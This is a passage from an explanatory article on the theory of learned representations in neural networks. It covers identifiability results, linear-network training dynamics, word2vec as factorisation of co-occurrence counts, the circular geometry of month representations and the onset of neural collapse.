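log p(y | x) − log p(r | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(r))

The left-hand side is the log odds of y against r. If a second network gives the same probabilities, it gives the same log odds, so

f₁(x) · (g₁(y) − g₁(r)) = f₂(x) · (g₂(y) − g₂(r))

Each further label supplies another equation of this kind. If the representations have M axes, take M labels besides the reference, and stack the differences g(y) − g(r) as the rows of a square matrix L₁ for the first network and L₂ for the second. Then L₁f₁(x) = L₂f₂(x), and if L₁ has an inverse,

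f₁(x) = L₁⁻¹L₂ · f₂(x)

The matrix L₁⁻¹L₂ is the same for every input, so the first representation is a linear map of the second.

For example, suppose two networks, each with two axes, sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses. The first has the readout vectors (0, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for horse. The second has (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the first network represents a photograph as (3, 4), its log odds are 3 for dog over cat and 4 for horse over cat. To give the same log odds, the second network's representation (a, b) must satisfy a + b = 3 and 2b = 4, so it must be (1, 2). In general, (p, q) in the first network becomes (p − q/2, q/2) in the second.

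The first axis gives the log odds of dog against cat in the first network, and those log odds minus half the log odds of horse against cat in the second. But both networks have a direction for dog against cat, which is the dog readout vector minus the cat readout vector. So the labels give certain directions at the last layer a definite meaning.

If a linear probe can recover a property from one network's representation, a suitably adjusted probe can recover it equally well from the other's. If the step from one input to a second equals the step from a third to a fourth in one network, those steps are also equal in the other. Angles and distances are not preserved, as the cosine example in the previous section showed.

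### How many dimensions the labels can fix

The proof requires M linearly independent differences between readout vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. With K labels, there are only K − 1 differences from the reference label's vector, and the difference between any other two vectors can be found by subtracting one of these from another. K labels can therefore determine at most K − 1 dimensions.

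A network that only tells cats from dogs has one such difference. Its labels fix only the log odds of cat against dog, so if the last layer has 100 axes, 99 dimensions remain free. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 axes in its last hidden layer, and its 1,000 image categories can fix at most 999 of those dimensions. The number of categories is not the limit in language models, which have far more tokens than axes. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 axes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

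The extra coordinate that Sevetlidis appended to a representation fails this condition because the readout vectors did not differ along it. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make the condition easy to meet when there are enough labels, since randomly drawn vectors are almost never linearly dependent.

Their proof builds on earlier work on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from nonlinear mixtures of them. Marconato and others extended the result in 2025 to networks whose representations have different numbers of axes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that such networks agree up to a linear map on a subspace of each representation.

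Roeder and colleagues tested how close the representations of trained networks come to being linear maps of each other. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. An average correlation of 1 means the representations are linear maps of each other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two axes, two networks with different starting weights approached 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In self-supervised image models, the correlation rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

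### From agreement between networks to hidden causes

Two networks can have matching representations even if neither matches anything in the world. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) connects representations to the hidden causes of the data, such as an animal's size or ear length. It assumes that the causes z determine the input x through an invertible function, which may be highly nonlinear, and that the log odds of the labels are weighted sums of the causes. The number of independent weighted sums is the effective dimension n′, which is again at most K − 1.

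Their first theorem covers representations with at least n′ axes. When the loss reaches its lowest possible value, the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so the subtraction argument applies with the true process in place of the second network. The representation must then be

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) is a remainder that the readout ignores. Although the input may be a tangled function of the causes, training on the labels undoes the tangle, up to a linear mixture. The remainder may be nonlinear or carry no useful information at all.

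This result relies heavily on the assumption about log odds. If the log odds depended on the square of an animal's size, then by the same argument the network would recover the square. The targets therefore determine whichever quantities set the log odds, and identifying those quantities with the causes a person would name requires a further assumption.

The second theorem is that a representation with fewer than n′ axes is generally distorted. Suppose eight causes affect the labels and the representation has six axes. Any linear map from eight dimensions to six sends some combination of the causes to zero. Changing the causes along that combination alters the true probabilities but not the network's, so bending the representation to reflect some of the change lowers the loss. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight causes, 64 classes and representations of two to ten axes. Nonlinear networks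 fitted the probabilities better than linear ones when there were fewer than eight axes, and both fitted them almost perfectly when there were eight or more.

### When a single axis matches a single cause

Neither theorem says anything about single axes, because A can mix the causes in any proportions. The third gives conditions under which each axis must carry exactly one cause:

- The representation has exactly as many axes as there are causes, and all the causes affect the labels.
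- Neither the causes nor the activations are ever negative.
- Within each class, the causes are independent and follow exponential distributions. The classes are equally common, and the causes have the same total entropy (a measure of unpredictability) in each.
- The representation's total variance within classes has a fixed value.
- Among the solutions with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation, which Zhou and Klindt call its energy.

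The proof relies on the fact that mixing causes raises a unit's energy, meaning its average squared activation, without changing its variance. Suppose two causes each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 within a class. A unit that copies one of them has an energy of 2, which is its variance plus the square of its mean. A unit that adds the two with weights of 0.71 also has a variance of 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its energy is 1 + 2 = 3.

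This argument would fail without the ban on negative values. Two copying units have a total energy of 4. Rotating them gives one unit with weights (0.71, 0.71) and energy 3, and another with weights (0.71, −0.71) and energy 1, so the total is still 4. The ban excludes the rotated pair because its second unit would have a negative activation whenever the second cause exceeded the first.

In their main experiment, Zhou and Klindt generated data from five causes and 100 classes, passed the causes through a fixed nonlinear network, and trained ReLU networks on the result. They scored each network by the average correlation between its axes and the causes, after matching them up as well as possible. Without weight decay, only three of ten runs reached a score of 0.9 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, half of them within about 133,500 updates. The next table shows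 the results of changing one condition at a time from that setting.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Linear output units in place of ReLU | 0.968 |
| Each cause's sign flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each cause's sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Unequal entropy across classes | 0.662 |
| Unequal entropy, with an added constant for each class in the readout | 0.962 |

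In practice, non-negative causes mattered far more than non-negative activations. The experiment isn't an exact test of the theorem, because weight decay penalises the weights and the theorem's penalty applies to the activations. In most of these conditions, a linear map could still recover the causes almost perfectly, even where the axes mixed them. With unequal entropy, for instance, the axis score fell to 0.662 but the linear fit was still 0.960.

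The fourth theorem covers the case where there are more causes than axes, but the causes are sparse, meaning at most k are active for any input. The labels depend on the causes only through n′ weighted sums. If no combination of up to 2k causes cancels out in these sums, the causes can be recovered from the part of the representation that the readout uses.

Suppose a layer with two axes stores three causes along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A representation of (2, 2) could come from the third cause at a strength of 2.83, or from the first two at a strength of 2 each. If only one cause is active at a time, the representation must come from the third. Sparsity therefore makes it possible to undo superposition, and Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work.

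The test used 16 causes and eight axes. A method that was given the directions in which the layer stored the causes, and that favored sparse solutions, recovered the causes' values almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression, which doesn't use sparsity, explained only about half of their variance. A method that had to learn the storage directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one cause was active at a time and did notably worse with two or three. The networks received the causes directly, without the nonlinear mixing, so the task was easier than the one the theorem describes.

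For real networks the true causes are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt looked for an indirect sign of recovery. If two networks have each isolated the same causes, their most interpretable units should resemble each other. Units with higher interpretability scores had closer counterparts in other networks in all twelve comparisons among four vision models. The correlations were weaker among three language models, and between two macaques' brains they were positive but not statistically significant. Shared training images or similar architectures could also produce this pattern.

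### What goes wrong without separate targets

Methods that use only the inputs fare worse. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn a separate axis for each cause in arbitrary data without labels.

Suppose a process draws pictures from two independent causes, an object's position and its brightness, which both follow the standard bell curve. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables, the sum and the difference of the originals, each divided by 1.41. These are also independent and follow the same curve. A second process could start from the new variables, rotate them back and then draw the picture, and it would produce the same distribution of pictures. A method that learns only from the pictures must return the same representation in both cases, and if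 its axes match the causes of one process, they mix the causes of the other.

The theorem applies to any independent causes with a probability density, not only to bell curves. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such replacements exist, and that in each one every new variable depends on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help, but notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right solution anyway.

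Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the causes well, but they found no way to identify those models without using the true causes as labels.

Labels rule out nonlinear replacements for the causes because the log odds change with the causes in a known form. Linear replacements remain possible, so a meaningful axis still requires a constraint such as sparsity or non-negative values. The same is true of next-word prediction, where the text supplies the labels.

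### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), nearly equal probabilities don't imply nearly linear agreement between the networks' representations. The paper measures how close the probabilities are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one network's probabilities when the other's are correct.

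In the counterexample, a network's two-dimensional representation groups each class into a cluster, and the clusters lie around a circle. A second network has the same clusters in a different order. Both networks give each input's own class the highest probability, but they disagree about which class comes second. Lengthening the readout vectors pushes the probabilities of the other classes towards zero, so this disagreement makes less and less difference to the networks' output distributions. In a simulation, the KL divergence between those distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew from length 3 to length 18. The average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

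The linear map argument is weakest where it uses logarithms. Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.0001 to "truck" for a photograph of a cat, and another assigns 0.000001. The difference hardly affects the loss, but it changes the log odds by about 4.6, and the equations for the representation contain the log odds.

This gets worse with ordinary labels, where every training input has a single correct answer. Two networks can then both bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero while their representations are far from linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on ten kinds of small photographs. In one run, the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the average canonical correlation was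 0.55. However, the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, so they are a better example of similar performance than of similar probabilities.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), gives a guarantee using a different measure of closeness, the difference between the networks' logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). If the average squared difference is small enough, the representations must be close to linear maps of each other. A small KL divergence implies a small difference in logits only if no label's probability is too close to zero. Even then, the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either network assigns. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

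The paper also tests the practical effect on distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of the crest. One group of students learned to match the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence as the loss, and another learned to match its logits. The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the attributes from each representation.

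| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of attribute probes | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching probabilities | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Chance accuracy for the attribute probes is 0.03. The students that matched probabilities classified birds slightly better than their teacher but lost almost all the attribute information that a linear probe could use. This may partly be a failure of optimisation, since the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. However, a student that matches logits may copy noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely classes. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the comparison on language models.

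Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that if a language model predicts tokens accurately, even if not perfectly, the distance between two tokens' readout vectors reflects how differently their contexts are distributed. Tokens that occur in similar contexts therefore get nearby vectors. The bounds include constants that depend on the model, which allow the space to be stretched, and an error term equal to the square root of the ratio of the prediction error to the rarer token's frequency. Because the measure of contextual difference runs from 0 to 1, the bounds are informative only if the prediction error is smaller than that frequency. For a token that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, the error would have to be below 0.0001.

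In Wang's simulation, which had 16 groups of tokens, distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with differences between the groups' contexts. The model received no group labels. Much of the geometry can therefore come from the text alone, at least for common tokens, even though prediction does not determine it exactly.

### Inner layers and repeated training runs

All these results concern the last layer, but researchers often want to interpret earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to those layers and distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to some simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every successful run recovers the true causes of the data, which statistical identifiability does not guarantee.

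Their theorem for inner layers requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, never stretching or shrinking small ones by more than a factor of 1 + L. If two networks have the same outputs, the distances between nearby inputs must then be nearly the same in their inner layers, so the inner representations nearly match after a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining error is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so reducing L tenfold reduces the bound only about threefold.

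Tripling one axis and dividing its readout weight by three, as in the previous section, would violate this condition for at least one of the two networks. Most ways of arranging the representations to draw an elephant would also violate it. The theorem thus rules out arbitrary geometries by restricting the network. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is hard to check, but point out that several common training techniques push networks toward satisfying it.

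To see how closely real networks agree, they compared pairs that differed only in their training run and measured the average mismatch as a fraction of the representation's diameter. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, reordering the axes left a mismatch of 0.219. The best rotation, with a uniform change of scale, reduced it to 0.150, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.131. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. As Godfrey and colleagues had found, the axes of one run were not just a reordering of another's. The linear agreement was not exact either, even in the language model, where the theory of Roeder and colleagues applies most directly.

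Independent component analysis can remove much of the remaining freedom. It rotates a representation until its axes are as statistically independent as possible. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this leaves only the order and signs of the axes undetermined. In the Pythia pair, the method achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering, and in a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images, 59%. The resulting axes are more reproducible than the original ones, but the method selects them after training, using the statistics of the activations.

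With stronger assumptions, the recovered axes match the true causes. The causes must be independent and must not follow a bell curve, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black picture meets this last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows for any process, so the two results are consistent. On four image datasets, an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis scored an average of 0.65 out of 1 for keeping the causes separate. The autoencoder alone scored 0.39, and the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59.

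### Which assumptions real training meets

| Assumption | What it supports | Whether real training meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities depend on inner products with readout vectors | Linear agreement at the last layer | Yes, in language models and most classifiers |
| More labels than dimensions | Linear agreement across the whole representation | Usually in language models; often not in classifiers |
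| Equal probabilities for every label | Exact linear agreement | Never exactly, and least reliably for unlikely labels |
| Log odds that are weighted sums of the causes | Linear recovery of the causes | Unknown, because nobody can observe the causes |
| At least as many axes as quantities that affect the log odds | Linear recovery of the causes | Plausible with few classes; doubtful in language models |
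| Exactly as many axes as causes, with no negative causes | One cause per axis | Unlikely outside simulations |
| Later layers that roughly preserve distances | Agreement at inner layers | Hard to check; some training techniques help |

The second and fifth rows have opposing implications for language models. A large vocabulary gives a language model far more labels than dimensions, so two models with the same probabilities would have to agree up to a linear map. But the true log odds of 50,000 tokens could depend on up to 49,999 independent quantities, and a model with 768 axes cannot represent them all linearly. If the true number is anywhere near that limit, the second theorem of Zhou and Klindt applies, and the best available representation is a distorted version of the causes. Two such models could then agree closely with each other because both distort the causes in the same way.

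## Small networks whose learning can be calculated

The proofs so far compare trained networks. For a few small networks, one can also work out which features appear during training, in what order and why. The family-tree network from the first section is the classic case, because its inputs contained no information about which people resembled each other.

### Features that the inputs did not contain

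Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) describes this network more fully than Rumelhart and colleagues' paper of the same year. The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each question switched on one person unit and one relationship unit. The person units fed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Since every person had a separate input unit, Colin's code differed as much from his sister Charlotte's as from that of Roberto, an Italian two generations older. Hinton chose these codes to remove any cues about which features would be useful.

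The network had to learn the similarities between people from the answers. Generation is a useful feature because a single rule about it can cover many facts. A husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a unit in the middle layer that detects "oldest generation" together with "husband" can favour all the oldest people as answers. The generation unit had an intermediate activation for the middle generation, although the data did not present generation as a quantity with three values. Apart from the nationality unit, most units did not encode the difference between the two families, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar codes, and facts about one family helped the network answer questions about the other.

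None of the six person units encoded sex, although it is as real a property of the people as their generation. According to Hinton, the task made the sex of the person in the question redundant, because each of the twelve relationship words, such as "aunt", already determines the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. Hinton suggested that a relationship like "spouse" would have created pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question as well, since the answer would then depend on it.

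The evidence for generalisation is thin. In one of Hinton's two runs, which started from different random weights, the network got only three of the four held-out facts right. Hinton was also cautious about naming units. He wrote that listing the people who turn a unit on avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. On this view, each unit divides the people into two sets, and a good representation is one whose divisions make the regularities easy to express. But he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should lead a network to generalise.

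### How a linear network learns one distinction at a time

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives part of such a theory for a simpler kind of network. The network has two layers of weights with no ReLU or other nonlinear function between them. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the targets are the item's properties. A single layer of weights could compute any function that this network can, but it would learn quite differently.

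What the network learns depends on a table of correlations between inputs (items) and targets (their properties). Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and has a strength called its singular value. For example, one mode might pair the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots.

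Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, as one-unit-per-item codes are, and that training starts from very small random weights. The modes then develop independently. Each behaves as if it had one incoming weight p and one outgoing weight q, and their product a = p·q is how much of the mode the network has learned. If the mode's singular value is s, backpropagation changes the two weights on each pass through the data by

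change in p = η · q · (s − a),   change in q = η · p · (s − a)

As in the two-unit example in the first section, the update to the incoming weight contains the outgoing weight as a factor. When p and q start out small and equal, a changes by about 2η · a · (s − a) per pass. Starting from a₀, its value after t passes is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2ηst))

This is an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because each weight's update is multiplied by the other weight, which is still tiny. Progress then accelerates, and stops as a approaches s. Learning a mode takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. A network with a single layer of weights has no second weight to multiply by, so its modes each close the same fraction of their remaining gap on every pass and all reach half strength together.

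### Four items and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its kingdom, and shares one with each item in the other kingdom. For the pattern that gives animals +1 and plants −1, the count for any item is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the singular value is its square root, √3. The pattern that gives every item +1 has 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the two patterns that separate items within a kingdom have 3 − 2 = 1. (Averaging over the four items would divide every singular value by four and leave their order unchanged.)

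The next table applies the learning curve with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.001.

| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Singular value | Passes to half strength, two layers | Passes to half strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | (1, 1, 1, 1) | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 149 | 69 |
| Animals against plants | (1, 1, −1, −1) | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 215 | 69 |
| Canary against salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 345 | 69 |
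| Oak against rose | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 345 | 69 |

The two-layer network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. Around pass 260, the hidden representations of the canary and the salmon are 0.55 apart, while those of the canary and the oak are 1.26 apart. By the end of training, these distances have grown to 1.41 and 1.65.

In between, the network makes a mistake that is not in its training data. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 near pass 260, then falls back to zero. At that stage it has learned that the salmon is an animal and that one of the two animals flies, but it has barely begun to tell them apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. The one-layer network never makes the mistake, because all the modes that affect this prediction grow together and cancel out at every step.

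The inputs in this example are as uninformative as Hinton's, so the grouping of canary with salmon comes entirely from the targets. If the canary and the oak moved, and the salmon and the rose had roots, the same calculation would group the canary with the oak.

The proofs about hidden geometry don't determine which of the many possible geometries training reaches. Saxe and colleagues show that when the starting weights are small and random, different runs reach hidden representations that differ by little more than a rotation. The distances of 0.55 and 1.26 above would therefore be nearly the same in every such run.

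### Which distinctions become modes

Broad distinctions are the strongest in data with a tree-like structure, though they need not be in other data. Saxe and colleagues generated tree-like data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of each property changing on each branch. They proved that the modes follow the branches of the tree and that broader splits have larger singular values. The network's representations therefore divide in stages, from kingdoms down to single items. Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks trained on animals and plants had shown the same sequence, which suggests that the result does not depend on the network being linear.

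Some categories are too weak to be learned at all. Suppose a category consists of K items that tend to share F properties, hidden among N items and M properties in total. Each of its properties occurs with probability p inside the category, and any property occurs with a lower probability q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · K·F / √(N·M)

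If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low. A person can define the category of red things that cannot swim, but no mode will correspond to it unless its members have many other properties in common.

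### Word vectors as a compressed table of counts

Word embeddings extend this idea from small invented datasets to ordinary text. Word2vec learns word and context vectors from pairs of words that occur near each other in unannotated text, plus k random pairs for every real one. It predicts the probability that a pair is real from the inner product of the word's vector and the context's vector. The target is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one, so the targets come from the text itself.

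Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the inner products should be. Suppose a text yields a million pairs. "Ice" occurs in 1,000 of them and "cold" is the context in 2,000, so by chance they would occur together twice. Suppose they actually do so 40 times. With k = 5, the training data contain 40 real pairs of "ice" and "cold" and about 10 random ones. The best prediction is therefore 40/50 = 0.8, which requires an inner product of log(40/10) = 1.39. In general the best inner product is

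log(actual count / count expected by chance) − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which linguists already used to measure word association. Here it is log 20 = 3.00, and subtracting log 5 = 1.61 gives 1.39. Training therefore approximates a table of these values, with one row per word and one column per context, by the product of two much smaller matrices.

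*What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) explains why the rows of this table should reflect meaning. Subtracting word B's row from word A's gives, for each context word, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of appearing near A to its probability of appearing near B. Words that could replace each other in most sentences therefore have similar rows. Analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" correspond to sums and differences of rows, which any linear compression of the table preserves. Word2vec's compression is not linear, so the argument applies exactly only to a variant with a squared loss.

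An embedding with a few hundred axes can only approximate a table for a vocabulary of nearly 190,000 words, the size Levy and Goldberg used. The formula for the ideal inner products does not determine which approximation training will find.

### The order in which word2vec learns

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small inner products, used a single vector for each word in both roles, and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them counted equally. The loss is then the squared difference between the inner products and a table with the entries

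(actual − expected) / ½(actual + expected)

For "ice" and "cold" this is (40 − 2)/21 = 1.81. For words that never occur together it is −2, whereas their PMI is minus infinity. A direct least-squares fit to the PMI table uses too much of its capacity on such pairs. On a standard set of analogies, embeddings made that way got 8.4% right, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 65.1% for the solvable version.

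Training the solvable version from small random weights follows nearly the same S-shaped curves as the canary example. The embedding learns the strongest pattern in the table first, then the next, until it runs out of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues trained a 200-dimensional embedding on two billion words of Wikipedia and listed the words nearest to each pattern's direction. The first direction was near "jones", "scott" and "frank", which they interpret as biography. The second was near "government" and "council". The third was near "adjacent" and "located", which they interpret as geography. The hundredth was near a mix of words including "doctor", "bar" and "oregon", and had no obvious interpretation.

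These topics are word2vec's closest counterpart to the animal-plant split, and they come from the text just as that split comes from the properties. But many concepts that people look for in embeddings are not single modes. Karkada and colleagues found that difference vectors, such as "man" minus "woman", typically combine a handful of strong modes with many weak ones. The strong modes carry most of what different word pairs have in common. Training adds the weak modes later, and they contribute mostly noise, so the direction for a concept can become less distinct as training continues.

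The solution relies on simplifications. Ordinary word2vec has separate word and context vectors, and Allen and colleagues prove that the two cannot be equal in the best least-squares fit to a typical PMI table. Karkada and colleagues derive the extension from specially aligned starting weights to random ones without a full proof, though they expect the derivation can be made rigorous. The main support for these shortcuts is the empirical finding that the directions word2vec learns closely match the calculated ones, although its modes mix slightly during training.

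The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the equations of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model of next-word prediction. The modes appear one after another with an ordinary squared loss but develop together with a suitably weighted one.

### Why the months form a circle

In language models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive this shape from word counts. They observe that the strength of the association between two months in text depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year.

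An example with four seasons shows why the theory predicts a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season. Apart from the pattern that all four share, the strongest patterns over winter, spring, summer and autumn are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with a strength of 0.8. An embedding with these two patterns puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), equally spaced on a circle. With twelve months, the strongest patterns are a cosine and a sine over the year, and weaker waves that complete two or more cycles add ripples. Historical years do not form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Both predictions fit the internal representations of a large language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

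The circle doesn't rely on the months occurring near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues removed every entry for a pair of months from the Wikipedia table, and embeddings with 1,000 axes still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, though the plot left out "May". Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their associations with the months are enough to recover the order. Associations with number words, which have no season, are not enough. A pattern that runs through much of the vocabulary is therefore hard to erase by deleting a few counts.

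The proofs cover only word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. A language model can adjust a word's representation to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain how.

### Structured inputs and nonlinear units

One-unit-per-item codes ensure that any similarity between representations comes from the targets. Photographs and sentences already resemble each other before training starts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a linear network in which both inputs and targets have structure. Their data contain red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and they ask whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. They measure this by the cosine between the two directions.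 At the end of training it is

(1 − √(νₓ·νᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓ·νᵧ))

where νₓ describes the inputs and νᵧ the targets. Each is 0 if the difference between squares and circles is the same in both colours, and 1 if the two differences are at right angles.

When νₓ is 0.25 and each of the four kinds of object has a separate label, νᵧ is 1 and the final cosine is 0.33, so some of the inputs' structure remains even though the labels are all equally different from one another. If the targets instead give shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0 and the cosine is 1, whatever the inputs look like. With separate labels and one-unit-per-item inputs, the cosine is 0. The calculation assumes a squared loss and a readout that adapts much faster than the hidden layer. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that in small transformers, structure from the inputs can also appear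 early in training and then fade.

Yang and colleagues extended their theory to very wide networks with nonlinear units. They found that units with an S-shaped function roughly follow the linear results, while ReLU networks depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. They also proved that both functions make the two directions less parallel than they were in the sums fed into the units. Measurements on the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 agreed with this proof.

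Some tasks, such as learning the family trees, are impossible without nonlinear units. A linear network would have to add one set of scores for the person to another for the relationship, so "aunt" would raise the scores of the same women whoever the question was about. Hinton noted that simple correlations would even point to wrong answers on the held-out facts, because the person in each question had appeared with other answers during training but never with the correct one. The theory of modes explains how targets can group items whose codes have nothing in common, but not how Hinton's network combined a person with a relationship.

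### Why a mode need not lie on an axis

In the linear network, each item has a definite position along each mode, but the modes can point in any direction through the hidden layer. The random starting weights determine these directions, so the animal-plant contrast is usually spread over many units. Karkada and colleagues note that their embeddings also have no privileged axes, because the loss depends only on inner products.

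Where two modes are equally strong, even the choice of modes is partly arbitrary. In the four-item example, the patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have a singular value of 1. One could replace them with (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which describe the same representation equally well, but the first groups the canary with the oak and the second groups it with the rose. The months have the same ambiguity because their circle has no natural starting point. A line from January to July is no more fundamental than one from April to October.

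Hinton's network had single units for nationality, generation and family branch, which the linear theory doesn't explain. His units applied an S-shaped function to each axis separately. This rules out free rotation, but doesn't by itself favour one feature per unit. Weight decay doesn't clearly favour it either. Hinton observed that weight decay sometimes split one unit's role between two units with half-sized weights, because the squares of two half-sized weights add up to half the square of one full-sized weight.

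## Experiments that change the labels

In the example with the canary and the oak, the input codes had nothing in common, so the targets alone determined which items ended up close together. Photographs and sentences do resemble one another, and grouping them by resemblance may give a different result from grouping them by label. To find out which grouping a representation follows, researchers have kept the inputs the same and changed the labels by merging classes, splitting them or assigning labels at random. Many of these experiments respond to a 2020 finding that seemed to show that the inputs play no role.

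### Neural collapse

A classifier usually gets every training image right well before its loss reaches zero, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last-layer representations when training continues past that point. They trained 480 models on seven image datasets, using three kinds of architecture and the same number of examples in every class. Four changes tended to happen together, and they named the combination neural collapse:

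- The representations of all training images with the same label converge on one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle.
- The readout vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as the class mean.
- The network's answer for an image becomes the class with the nearest mean.

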